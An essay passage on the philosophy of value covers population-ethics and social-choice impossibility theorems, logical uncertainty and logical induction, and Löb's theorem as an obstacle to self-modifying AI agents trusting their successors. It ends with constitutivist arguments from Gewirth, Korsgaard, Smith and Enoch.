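- There is some group of excellent lives such that adding it is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

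No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. None of them implies that adding a happy person always makes the world better, so someone who rejects the first step of Parfit's argument must still reject at least one of them. Each condition is also weaker than the principles people usually argue about. The last, for instance, forbids only a worse version of the repugnant conclusion, in which some people also have terrible lives.

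Philosophers have found several ways out, and none is free.

Some accept that Z is better than A, arguing that we can't properly imagine a hundred thousand lives, or that we picture a life at 3 as worse than it is. In 2021 more than two dozen philosophers and economists published a joint statement that a theory shouldn't be rejected just because it implies the repugnant conclusion. But people who simply add up welfare also have to reject Arrhenius's last condition.

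Others give up transitivity. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Larry Temkin argues that what matters when comparing two situations may depend on which two they are. Equality might decide between Z and A+, while the quality of the best lives might decide between A and Z. But a planner whose preferences followed these judgements would prefer A to Z, Z to A+ and A+ to A, and so would pay the dealer and still end up with population A. Arrhenius has restated his results in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming that "better than" is transitive.

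A third group thinks that A and A+ are incomparable, meaning that adding a life at 1 makes the world neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it equally good either. Parfit favoured an answer of this sort in his last work on the subject. Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is greedy. Everyone in A gains a point, which is surely an improvement, but once we also add supposedly neutral lives, we can no longer call the result better. This option also fails to satisfy Arrhenius's conditions, which require certain populations to be at least as good as others.

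### Three voters

The theorems in population ethics limit which principles a person can consistently hold, but they don't determine which one to give up. People have to judge which principle seems least plausible, and they disagree. Harman similarly said that logic doesn't determine which of several inconsistent beliefs to give up.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting makes this easy to see. Suppose three friends vote on where to spend the afternoon:

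| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Park | Churchyard | Cricket pitch |
| 2 | Churchyard | Cricket pitch | Park |
| 3 | Cricket pitch | Park | Churchyard |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer the park to the churchyard, voters 1 and 2 prefer the churchyard to the cricket pitch, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the cricket pitch to the park. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is coherent.

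Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With at least two voters and at least three options, no method of combining voters' rankings into a transitive group ranking meets all four of the following conditions. The method must work for every possible set of rankings. If every voter prefers one option to another, the group must rank the first above the second. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. No single voter's preferences may always determine the group's.

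Textbooks usually prove that a method which meets all the conditions except the last is a dictatorship. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, instead show directly that any method which meets the four conditions will produce a circular ranking from some set of votes, and that for some votes the circle includes every option, so nothing comes first or last. Both proofs establish the same incompatibility, but people may draw different conclusions from it. Someone who reads the first may conclude that a group needs a dictator if it wants a ranking, and someone who reads the second that a fair group can't always have a ranking. A third person may decide that the group should take account of more than rankings, such as how strongly people feel.

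### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result that seems to go further and determine what we should value. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that society's ranking of lotteries does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individuals' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If we also assume that utilities are comparable between people and that everyone counts equally, society should prefer whatever has the highest expected total utility. Harsanyi regarded this as utilitarianism, which it closely resembles.

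A case with two people shows how a few assumptions can lead to a strong conclusion. Suppose outcome L gives them utilities of 4 and 0, outcome R gives them 0 and 4, and outcome E gives them 2 each.

1. If we toss a fair coin between L and R, each person has an expected utility of 2. So each is indifferent between the toss and E.
2. Since everyone is indifferent, society is too.
3. Society's preferences satisfy the axioms, so the toss is worth the average of L and R to it.
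4. Society is impartial, so L and R are equally good, and the toss is exactly as good as either.
5. So E is exactly as good as L.

Anyone who thinks it better for two people to have 2 each than for one of them to have everything must reject a premise. Peter Diamond proposed in 1967 rejecting the axioms for society. If two people have an equal claim to something indivisible, tossing a coin may be fairer than handing it to one of them, even if it doesn't matter which of them gets it. A society that values this fairness violates independence, because it prefers the toss to either of its possible results.

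Amartya Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark later worked it out in detail. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent people's preferences between lotteries, and we can't assume that they also measure how well off people are. Suppose everyone is cautious and ranks lotteries over their own life by the expected square root of their welfare. This satisfies all the axioms, so the quantities we add up under the theorem are square roots. If one person has a welfare of 100 and another has 0, the sum is 10 + 0 = 10. If they have 36 each, it is 6 + 6 = 12. Society should therefore prefer the second outcome, although total welfare falls from 100 to 72, so the theorem still holds but doesn't support utilitarianism in this case.

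Harsanyi's defenders can answer that these utilities do measure welfare. Broome, for example, has argued that we have no clear idea of amounts of good apart from how we weigh them against one another, including under risk. If he is right, a unit of utility is a unit of welfare, and the square roots never arise. But this is a claim about what welfare is, and nobody has derived it from the axioms.

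The weights matter even more for the grass-counter. Suppose he ranks lotteries for society by giving his own utility a weight of one and everyone else's zero. His ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It also meets Harsanyi's condition, because whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, he is too. He could therefore have the whole town count grass for him, if that raised his own utility, and still satisfy every assumption of the theorem. To rule out his ranking, we have to add the assumption that other people count as much as he does.

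## Proofs about agents that examine their own reasoning

Someone whose values satisfy every axiom may still be unable to work out what those values imply for a particular choice. Suppose a woman resolves to give $1,000 to charity if and only if the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is even. The digit couldn't have been different, so a necessary truth determines what she must do to keep her resolution, but no known method could calculate that digit before the last stars burn out.

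The digit of pi matters to her only because of what she resolved to do. If her brother resolves to give exactly when it is odd, he must do the opposite of what she must do. Neither can act on the digit without knowing it, so they need some way to decide what to believe in the meantime.

### Certainty about every theorem

The standard theories of belief cannot represent her doubt. In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, a person knows whatever is true in every possible world compatible with what they know. Theorems are true in all worlds, so the theory implies that everyone knows every theorem. Philosophers call this problem logical omniscience, and Jaakko Hintikka identified it in 1962. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes how later work found the problem to be wider than he thought. For instance, these models imply that anyone who knows one sentence knows every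 sentence logically equivalent to it. Harman objected that norms of belief demand too much of people, but these models go further and describe people as already meeting that demand.

Probability theory has the same feature, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to claims about pi. If the woman's digit is in fact even, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even, because in classical logic a provable truth follows from anything. Probability theory therefore requires her to be at least as sure that the digit is even as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

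The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that someone who breaks them will accept bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose the woman thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, and pays 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is odd. If the digit is even, it is even in every possible world, so she is certain to lose her 50 cents. The philosopher Ellery Eells complained in 1990 that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that she doesn't in order to exploit her. The usual argument therefore counts her as irrational, although her only failing is that she hasn't done a calculation nobody can do.

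In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard, based on what is possible as far as the person knows rather than on what is logically possible. The woman must be certain of a theorem only once she knows it is a theorem, and a set of bets counts against her only if it loses in every case she hasn't ruled out. She may therefore give "even" a probability of 50%, but she may also give it 1%, as long as she gives "odd" 99%. Hacking's standard requires her beliefs to fit what she has already worked out, but it doesn't determine what she should think about the rest.

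### A market in theorems

Garrabrant and his colleagues offer a partial solution called logical induction, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence of arithmetic has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. A slow process produces theorems as the market runs. By day *n*, for example, it might have produced every theorem that has a proof of at most *n* characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

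The traders are simple programs that buy and sell shares. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. These gains and losses are calculated at each stage under every assignment of truth values consistent with what the slow process has proved so far. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and make 50 cents on each once the proof appeared. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

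A trader can profit from a bad price without knowing the digit. If "even" costs 40 cents and "odd" costs 45, it can buy both for 85 cents and hold a pair worth $1 whatever the digit is. If the market instead keeps pricing "even" at 70 cents for successive distant digits, and half of them are even, a trader that sells a share in each will average about 20 cents a digit as the answers come in. Prices that leave no such opportunities must be consistent with both the logical relations between sentences and the statistics of similar cases.

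Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can calculate prices that meet the criterion. Their algorithm works roughly as follows.

1. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, with a cap on how much each of them can lose.
2. It considers a rule for adjusting prices: raise the price of any share that the large trader would buy, and lower the price of any it would sell, keeping every price between zero and $1.
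3. The traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Brouwer's fixed point theorem then guarantees that there are some prices that the rule leaves unchanged.
4. At those prices the large trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit.
5. The algorithm searches for a close approximation to those prices, which lets the large trader gain at most 2^−*n* dollars on day *n*. The total gain is then less than $1 for ever.

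A reasoner with such prices gives each theorem a probability that approaches 1 over time, and is often confident of theorems long before the slow process proves them. For example, a program might take a very long time to run but always output 0, 1 or 2. The reasoner will learn to expect one of those outputs for each new input, even if the axioms don't imply that the pattern holds in general. It also learns to give about 10% to the claim that a late digit of pi is a 7, if those digits are as hard to predict as they seem. By the same reasoning, it would give about 50% to the claim that the digit is even.

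This answers the question Hacking left open well, but it doesn't help the woman much. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, since it wastes resources and doesn't choose which questions to think about. Its guarantees also concern the long run. They prove that the market would still meet the criterion if we set every price to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, so nothing the woman believes in her lifetime could violate it. As a standard for judging a particular person's beliefs, logical induction therefore requires even less than Hacking does. But it does show that a reasoner can doubt necessary truths indefinitely without any efficient trader being able to exploit it endlessly.

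### Trusting tomorrow's beliefs

The woman might also ask whether she should trust whatever she will believe after another year of thought. For a logical inductor, meaning a reasoner whose prices meet the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a result that they state roughly as:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

Here φ is a sentence, and ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to zero". Suppose the reasoner assigns 50% to "even" today. If it supposes that next year it will assign "even" more than 95%, then under that supposition it should assign "even" at least about 95% now. It also never expects to become more confident on average, because if it did, it would already have raised its probability.

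Sentences that refer to the reasoner's own beliefs seem to threaten this trust. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 80% on day *n*. A probability of 50% that day makes the sentence true, so the price was too low, while 90% makes it false, so the price was too high. Over a sequence of such sentences, the market price settles ever closer to 80%, so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Traders' orders have to change continuously with the price, because a trader that bought heavily at 79.99 cents and sold heavily at 80 would leave no stable price.

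The theorem about trust also uses a slightly blurred boundary, at *p*, and would be false with a sharp one. If the reasoner supposes that it will give the paradoxical sentence a probability of exactly 80%, it can deduce that the sentence is false, so it shouldn't adopt that later belief.

### Löb's theorem

An agent that accepts only what it can prove has a harder time trusting itself. Suppose it reasons in a system T with enough arithmetic to encode sentences as numbers and so express statements about T's own proofs. □P means "T proves P". The agent would like to know that T's proofs are reliable, which means knowing □P → P ("if T proves P, then P") for every sentence P.

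Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is possible only for sentences that T can prove anyway:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof uses three facts about T. If T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable. T proves that *modus ponens* works for its own theorems, so □(A → B) and □A together give □B. And T proves that if A is provable, then "A is provable" is provable too. The proof also uses a standard technique, due to Gödel, for writing sentences that refer to themselves, which gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P, or "if this sentence is provable, then P".

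1. T proves S → (□S → P), from the definition of S.
2. By the first two facts, T proves □S → (□□S → □P).
3. By the third fact, T proves □S → □□S. Combining this with step 2, it proves □S → □P.
4. We assumed that T proves □P → P. So T proves □S → P.
5. But S is equivalent to □S → P, so T proves S.
6. By the first fact, T proves □S. From this and step 4, T proves P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". If T could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent T can't prove that conditional, and therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Since T proves that 0 is not 1, the conditional is equivalent in T to "T never proves that 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

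T can't express "whatever T proves is true" in a single sentence. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) sets Löb's theorem beside Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula in the language of arithmetic is satisfied by exactly the codes of the true sentences. The claim therefore has to be written as an infinite list of statements, □P → P for each sentence P. By Löb's theorem, T proves one of these statements only if it already proves P.

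None of this is a reason to doubt T. If T is sound, every entry on the list is true, and a mathematician working outside T may have good grounds for believing them all.

### Approving a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) showed why the theorem matters to an agent that builds other agents. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

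Suppose the grass-counter designs a machine to carry on his work after he dies. He doesn't want it to harm the lawns, so he designs it to act only when it has proved in T that the action is harmless. Later the machine can build a faster one with the same aims, system T and rule. Building the new machine is also an action, so the old machine must first prove in T that building it is harmless.

1. It must prove that whatever the new machine does will be harmless.
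2. It can't check those actions one by one, because the new machine will think of things that the old one can't foresee.
3. It can prove that the new machine will do something only if T proves it harmless, since the new machine follows that rule.
4. To finish, it needs to prove that if T proves an action harmless, the action is harmless.
5. By Löb's theorem, a general proof of this would let T prove that every action is harmless, including burning down the park.

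So if T is sound, the old machine can't finish the proof this way. The entry *tiling agents* on the forum LessWrong calls this inability to establish trust the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle is odd because the new machine reasons exactly as the old one does. The old machine would act on a proof it had found itself, but it can't use the fact that the new machine will have found one.

Adopting trust as a new axiom doesn't help much. If the axiom covers the enlarged system that contains it, then by Löb's theorem that system can prove every statement, including false ones. If it covers only T, it is safe as long as T is sound, but the machine now reasons in a stronger system, whose reliability it can't prove. It can still approve a successor that uses T. A machine with ten such axioms, each stating that the system below is reliable, could approve a successor with nine, and so on, but the eleventh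 machine in the line would have none left and couldn't approve another like itself.

At least one well-known machine design requires proof, though engineers might object that no real machine would. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It can still make many improvements, such as replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one that it can check completely. The obstacle arises when the proof depends on the reliability of reasoning that the new version has yet to do.

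Another suggestion is to limit the length of the proofs. For a single action and a fixed limit of *k* symbols, T can prove that if it has a proof of at most *k* symbols that the action is harmless, then the action is harmless. The proof consists of checking every string up to that length. If one of them proves the action harmless, T can use that proof directly, and if none does, the "if" clause is false. But this means doing all the new machine's reasoning in advance.

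The old machine needs a general argument that works for every *k*, but a bounded form of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch, is an obstacle. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), if a system proves, for every *k* above some number, that φ(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then φ(*k*) does have a proof that short for every *k* above some possibly larger number. So a general argument for trusting short proofs again establishes too much. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a related open problem, which asks how long the shortest proof of P might have to be, given a proof of □P → P that is *k* symbols long.

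### Confidence instead of proof

People approve successors without proving anything about them. Teachers train students who will have ideas the teachers never had, and mathematicians generally trust the results they will reach next year. The most promising remedies for the Löbian obstacle likewise require high probability instead of proof.

In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed probabilistic reflection, in which an agent's probabilities for statements about its own probabilities are accurate to within any margin, however small, but never exactly. The small margin avoids paradox much as the market's continuous orders do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a partial way around the obstacle. The paper's own design for self-improving systems requires a system to trust its successor only approximately, and only for a limited period.

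Logical induction makes this trust more precise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor working from T becomes nearly certain that no proof of a contradiction in T is shorter than some limit, even if the limit grows as fast as any computable function. However, its probability that T has no contradictions of any length never approaches 1.

A better algorithm wouldn't remove this gap. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method of forming beliefs can both become fully consistent in the limit and approach certainty in a general claim about numbers as it sees that every instance is true. But a successor acts for a finite time, so anyone building one may need only near certainty about finite stretches.

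It is less clear how to get from trusting a successor's beliefs to trusting its actions. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. The results rely on assumptions about how the agent makes decisions instead of requiring proof, so they don't conflict with Löb's theorem.

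The Löbian obstacle doesn't depend on what the machines are for. If we replace "harmless" in the five steps with "good for counting grass" or "good for burning grass", the proof fails at the same point. The probabilistic remedies don't favour either machine. A logical inductor's shares pay out on sentences of arithmetic, and a trader can't profit from "the woman ought to give to charity" unless someone first supplies axioms that settle it.

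Löb's theorem makes one unusual aim impossible to achieve. An agent that reasons in a consistent system like T, and wants for its own sake to prove within that system that the system's conclusions are always true, will fail. An agent with other aims can keep them, pursue them successfully and build a successor that does the same, but it can't use its own system to prove that every conclusion the system reaches in pursuit of those aims will be true.

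## Arguments from what it is to be an agent

The theorems about coherence and self-trust leave an agent's final values open. Kant and his successors hoped to constrain those values by asking what people commit themselves to simply by acting. If the grass-counter couldn't count a single blade without presupposing that other people matter, his critic could point out that he already accepts this, and wouldn't need to derive an "ought" from facts about grass.

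Constitutive arguments start from what makes someone an agent. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) argues that constitutivists must derive norms from features that every agent has, and must also show that being an agent isn't optional in the way that playing chess is. The rules of chess follow from what chess is, but they bind only people who choose to play.

Agency looks like a better starting point than most other things we have in common. Walden observes that he is made mostly of carbon, but he doesn't decide what to do as a carbon-based life form. He can therefore sensibly ask why he should care about being one. But anyone who asks what to do is already thinking as an agent. *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* attributes to J. David Velleman the view that the demands of practical reason belong to the point of view of anyone deciding what to do,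 rather than to the fabric of the world. They would then be objective in much the way logic is, if logic is constitutive of thought.

### Gewirth's steps

Alan Gewirth gave the most explicit argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). An agent supposedly has to accept each step from his own point of view, because denying it would contradict his being an agent. Applied to the grass-counter, the argument would go as follows.

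1. I act for a purpose, which is to count grass.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. To act for this purpose, or for any other, I need freedom and well-being. Freedom means controlling what I do by my own unforced choice, and well-being includes life, health and basic abilities.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which means that other people ought at least not to take them away.
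6. My being an agent with purposes is enough to justify this claim.
7. So I must accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

"Good" in step 2 doesn't mean morally good. It means only that the man thinks counting worth doing, for whatever reason.

Gewirth supports step 6 by considering a man who claims a right to freedom because he is a gifted mathematician, which is a narrower basis than being an agent. The man has to admit that he would have no such right if he lost his gift. But he would still be an agent, and by the first five steps he would still have to claim the right, so he contradicts himself. Step 7 then relies on the consistency principle that if a feature is enough to justify one person's claim, it is enough to justify the same claim by anyone else who has it.

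The argument starts from the man's own judgement that counting is good, so it doesn't break Hume's law. It aims to prove that no agent can consistently deny that rights exist, and therefore that agents who ignore other people's rights are irrational. It doesn't try to prove that rights exist.

### From needing something to having a right to it

Most critics attack step 5. The grass-counter needs his eyesight to count, so he has a reason to protect it, but it isn't obvious that his need obliges other people to do anything. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right is quite different from claiming to need something, because rights presuppose socially established rules, which some societies have lacked.

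Gewirth argues that the man can't deny that other people ought to leave him free. If he did, he would have to accept that they may take away his freedom, and he can't accept that because he regards his freedom as something he must have.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), pointed out that people can decline to make a rule against interference without making a rule that permits it. The grass-counter might make no rules for others. He could want people to leave him alone, fight anyone who tried to drag him off the lawn, and have no opinion about what they are entitled to do.

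In *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), Deryck Beyleveld defends Gewirth against many published objections. He thinks many critics misread step 5 as already claiming a moral right, which other people would have reason to respect. Gewirth needs only a claim that the man makes from his own standpoint and for his own purposes. If the man holds that he must have his freedom, and he can't have it unless others leave him alone, then from his standpoint they ought to leave him alone. He needn't suppose they would agree. This is a fairly good answer to Williams, because someone who needs his freedom for everything he cares about can hardly be neutral about whether people take it.

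However, this makes step 7 harder to defend. If the man's "ought" only expresses what his own purposes require, consistency requires him to admit that the same kind of "ought" follows from other people's purposes. He must accept that the mayor, from her standpoint, has to claim freedom for herself, but it doesn't follow that he has to claim it for her. Two chess players who each aim to win can each hold that the other ought to blunder, without either contradicting themselves.

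Beyleveld would reply that by step 6 the man's claim rests on his being an agent, which is just as true of the mayor. But Gewirth's argument for step 6 excludes only grounds that the man could lose while remaining an agent, such as his gift for mathematics. It doesn't exclude his being himself, which he can't lose. So he may say that he claims freedom because these purposes are *his*, and that everyone else may make the corresponding claim. To rule this out, Gewirth has to assume that a justification must be equally good from everyone's point of view, which is much of what he wanted to prove.

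Beyleveld has also argued, more modestly, that people who already accept human rights are committed to Gewirth's principle. This argument may be useful in law and politics, but it gives the grass-counter no reason to accept human rights.

### Korsgaard's regress

Christine Korsgaard tries to show that valuing anything commits a person to valuing people, without relying on a claim to rights. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she begins with the human ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. The grass-counter wants to count, but he can ask whether his desire is a reason to count. If he goes ahead after reflecting, he treats the desire as a reason.

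Korsgaard then asks what makes counting worth doing. She thinks nothing about grass could make it worthwhile on its own, and that our ends have value because we choose them on reflection. The man must therefore regard himself as able to make an end worth pursuing by choosing it. Following Kant, she calls this capacity humanity. She concludes that if he values anything, he must value his own humanity, and must then value other people's too.

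Realists dispute the first step. They hold that if counting is worth doing, it is because of what counting is like, and the man's choice responds to that value instead of creating it. Followers of Hume may say that he likes counting and that the explanation ends there. On either view, explaining why he counts doesn't lead back to the value of his humanity.

The second move is from conferring value to having it. A university can confer doctorates without holding one. The grass-counter might likewise think his choices determine what is worth doing and still have a low opinion of himself. Korsgaard can answer that he at least treats himself as having authority over what he does. That seems right, but treating himself this way is weaker than thinking that his humanity is an end that nobody may ever treat merely as a means.

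G. A. Cohen, in a commentary printed in Korsgaard's book, describes a Mafioso whose sense of who he is requires him to kill for the family. If reasons come from the identities we endorse on reflection, he seems to have an obligation to murder. Korsgaard accepts that the obligation is real in a sense, but says that his deeper identity as a human being requires him to give up crime. Her answer depends on the regress, because without it we have no reason to think that his identity as a human being takes priority over his identity as a Mafioso.

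Korsgaard's last step is from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone else's. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could understand, and she thinks reasons are public in a similar way. If you torment a stranger and she calls on you to stop, Korsgaard argues, you can't hear her words as mere noise, and by understanding them you acknowledge that she has given you a reason. But we often understand people's reasons without sharing them. A chess player can see why her opponent wants to take her queen without having any reason to help him.

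Velleman starts from a thinner aim. He thinks people who act are always trying, among other things, to do what makes sense to them, and he claims only that this aim tends to push us towards morality. Ferrero notes that Velleman also leaves open what counts as making sense, so one agent may want a good story about his life and another a good psychological explanation. The grass-counter has both, since he loves counting and arranges his life around it.

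### Thirty years after *The Moral Problem*

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) started instead from what people would want if they reasoned perfectly. On this view, a desire is immune to criticism if the person would still have it after correcting all their mistakes about how to achieve things and making their desires as general, coherent and unified as possible. Smith saw that perfect reasoners might still want quite different things, so he added that something is desirable only if they would all come to want it.

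*Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) explains why this convergence couldn't be a coincidence. If everyone in the actual world happened to want only pleasure, we would all agree, but people in another possible world might all agree on something else. Morality would then depend on which desires people happened to start with. So Smith needed every possible perfect reasoner to converge. In 1994 he expected that philosophical argument would gradually bring this about, as religious thinking declined and people became better at critical thinking.

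Smith now calls that argument a failure, and illustrates it with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both reason superbly, and each has considered the other's premises and found satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Yet Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, meaning roughly that he judges actions by principles that people could justify to one another. We can't identify the better reasoner by asking whose premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because what is desirable was supposed to depend on what the best reasoners agree about. In his book, Smith blamed such disagreements on group-think and intellectual arrogance, but he admits that he couldn't say what these were without assuming which desires the best reasoners would have. The attempt to restore compulsion by considering only minds that reason well was circular in the same way.

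Smith has since looked for an argument that starts from agency alone. In *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, Smith considers an argument inspired by Kant about self-governing agents. These agents know what they would want if their beliefs and desires worked perfectly, and they act on that knowledge.

1. Each agent capable of self-governance is self-governing in some possible world.
2. So, for any group of these agents, there is a possible world in which all of them are self-governing.
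3. In that world they don't interfere with one another, and they help one another to gain and keep the capacity.
4. They can do this only if, with perfectly working beliefs and desires, they would want to help and not to interfere.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, for the same reason that "every runner could win the race" doesn't imply that they could all win it. Smith's example is an agent whose only desire is to stop somebody else from governing himself. Either of them could succeed, but there is no possible world in which both do. To exclude her, we would need to show that something is wrong with her desire, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

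### What the best agents would want

The replacement relies on the idea that some kinds of things have their own standards for what counts as a good example. We don't have to approve of parasites to rank them by how well they live off their hosts. Smith thinks that we can likewise rank agents by how well they find out what the world is like and satisfy their desires. An ideal agent would do both as reliably as possible, so that its success didn't depend on luck.

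A lecture from 2018, Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, explains how this might lead to particular final values.

1. Suppose an agent wants, for its own sake, to believe that grass is red. Grass is green, so he can't both satisfy this desire and know what colour grass is.
2. To be reliable whatever else he wants, an ideal agent therefore needs a stronger desire not to interfere with his own knowledge.
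3. He could also ruin his future plans by what he does now. So he needs desires to preserve his abilities and not to interfere with his later self.
4. Other people can ruin his plans too. He will be most secure if they want to help him and not to interfere, and if they have enough self-control to act accordingly even when they don't feel like it.
5. An ideal agent's neighbours are therefore ideal agents as well, and all of them want to help everyone develop and keep these abilities and not to interfere with anyone.

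Smith now thinks this gives him the necessary convergence he was looking for, although it covers much less than he once hoped. In his view, all possible ideal agents share the desires to help and not to interfere, because having these desires is part of what makes them ideal. Their other desires can be for anything, and he compares these to a taste for a particular flavour of ice cream, which people can acquire, lose or never have without making a mistake.

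The fourth step differs from the earlier ones because a desire to help others doesn't protect the agent who has it, as a desire not to deceive himself does. If the grass-counter wants to help his neighbours, this protects them, and he depends on their wanting to help him. Smith defends this step by comparing other people to an agent's earlier selves, since both can interfere with what he is trying to do now. A critic could accept the comparison but object that someone might be secure because he is very powerful or lives alone on an island. Smith replies that this security is fragile, because the agent might have had stronger neighbours. Smith's own ideal agents are also fragile, because they depend on their neighbours' self-control, but he thinks they are less so.

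Smith argues only that his account of ideal agents is better than a rival based on Hume, not that it is the best one. He also admits that his argument leaves vague how much weight helping, not interfering and doing what we want should each have. Philosophy might settle some of this, but he thinks people will have to settle much of the rest by agreeing on social rules.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it establishes only a requirement that an agent can fail to meet. An agent who doesn't care about others is still an agent, though further from the ideal. Similarly, a parasite that is bad at living off its host falls short of the ideal for parasites, but nobody thinks it ought to be better at it. So the grass-counter may ask why he should want to be a good example of an agent.

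### Agents and shmagents

In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) argues that every constitutive argument fails against a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be constitutive of agency. If Korsgaard says that all action aims at making oneself a unified person, the shmagent replies that he doesn't care whether he counts as acting and is "perfectly happy being a shmagent".

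In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) explains Enoch's objection with a game of chess in a building about to collapse. The best move may be to advance the rook, but the player should run instead. The aim of chess gives her a reason to move the rook only if she has a reason to be playing. Enoch argues that the aim of agency likewise gives us reasons only if we have a reason to be agents, and that this reason can't come from the aim itself.

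Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It covers everything else we do, since a person who plays chess, stops playing or takes up draughts is acting throughout. We also use it to decide whether any activity is worth doing, including agency itself. Someone who wonders whether to end her life is weighing reasons, so she is still acting as an agent while she decides. A shmagent who argues with us is also acting as an agent. One who doesn't exchange reasons may produce the sounds of Enoch's speech, as a parrot could, but would not have raised an objection.

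Enoch suggests that even if the shmagent can't leave the game, he might play it half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero compares this to someone who plays chess at gunpoint. She moves the pieces correctly but isn't trying to win, so she is only pretending to play. But pretending is itself an intentional action, so the shmagent can't merely pretend to act.

Enoch's main rejoinder is that we may have no reason to do something even if we can't avoid doing it. Silverstein gives the example of somebody falling from a great height, who can't stop falling but doesn't thereby have a reason to fall. Ferrero himself grants that constitutivists may show only that a sceptic can't coherently press this challenge, not that the sceptic is wrong. He compares their position to that of people who argue against scepticism about the external world. Barry Stroud's well-known objection to those arguments is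 that even if nobody can think without believing certain things, it doesn't follow that those things are true.

Enoch's *Shmagency Revisited* (2010) uses the comparison with scepticism about knowledge. We can worry about whether we know anything without meeting a sceptic. Similarly, ordinary agents might notice that they can't help having some aim and still wonder whether it matters, even if there is no actual shmagent outside agency to talk to them.

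Silverstein goes further than Enoch in one respect by denying that agency is inescapable, since we stop being agents whenever we fall asleep. We may have to act in order to leave agency, but we can still leave it, just as he can leave his office even though he has to move to do so. An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, and the norms of agency may imply that she should take a nap or throw herself on a grenade to save her friends. Silverstein argues that constitutivists should instead rely on the connection between agency and reasons. On his view, we can ask what reasons we have only from the point of view of an agent, so a shmagent has no further question to ask.

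*New Shmagency Worries* (2019) denies that this solves the problem, because even if it is self-defeating for agents to choose to become shmagents, there could be beings already outside agency who are considering whether to enter it. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* defends the opposite view, that agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a local tax can bind everyone who lives in a town, whether or not they have a reason to live there.

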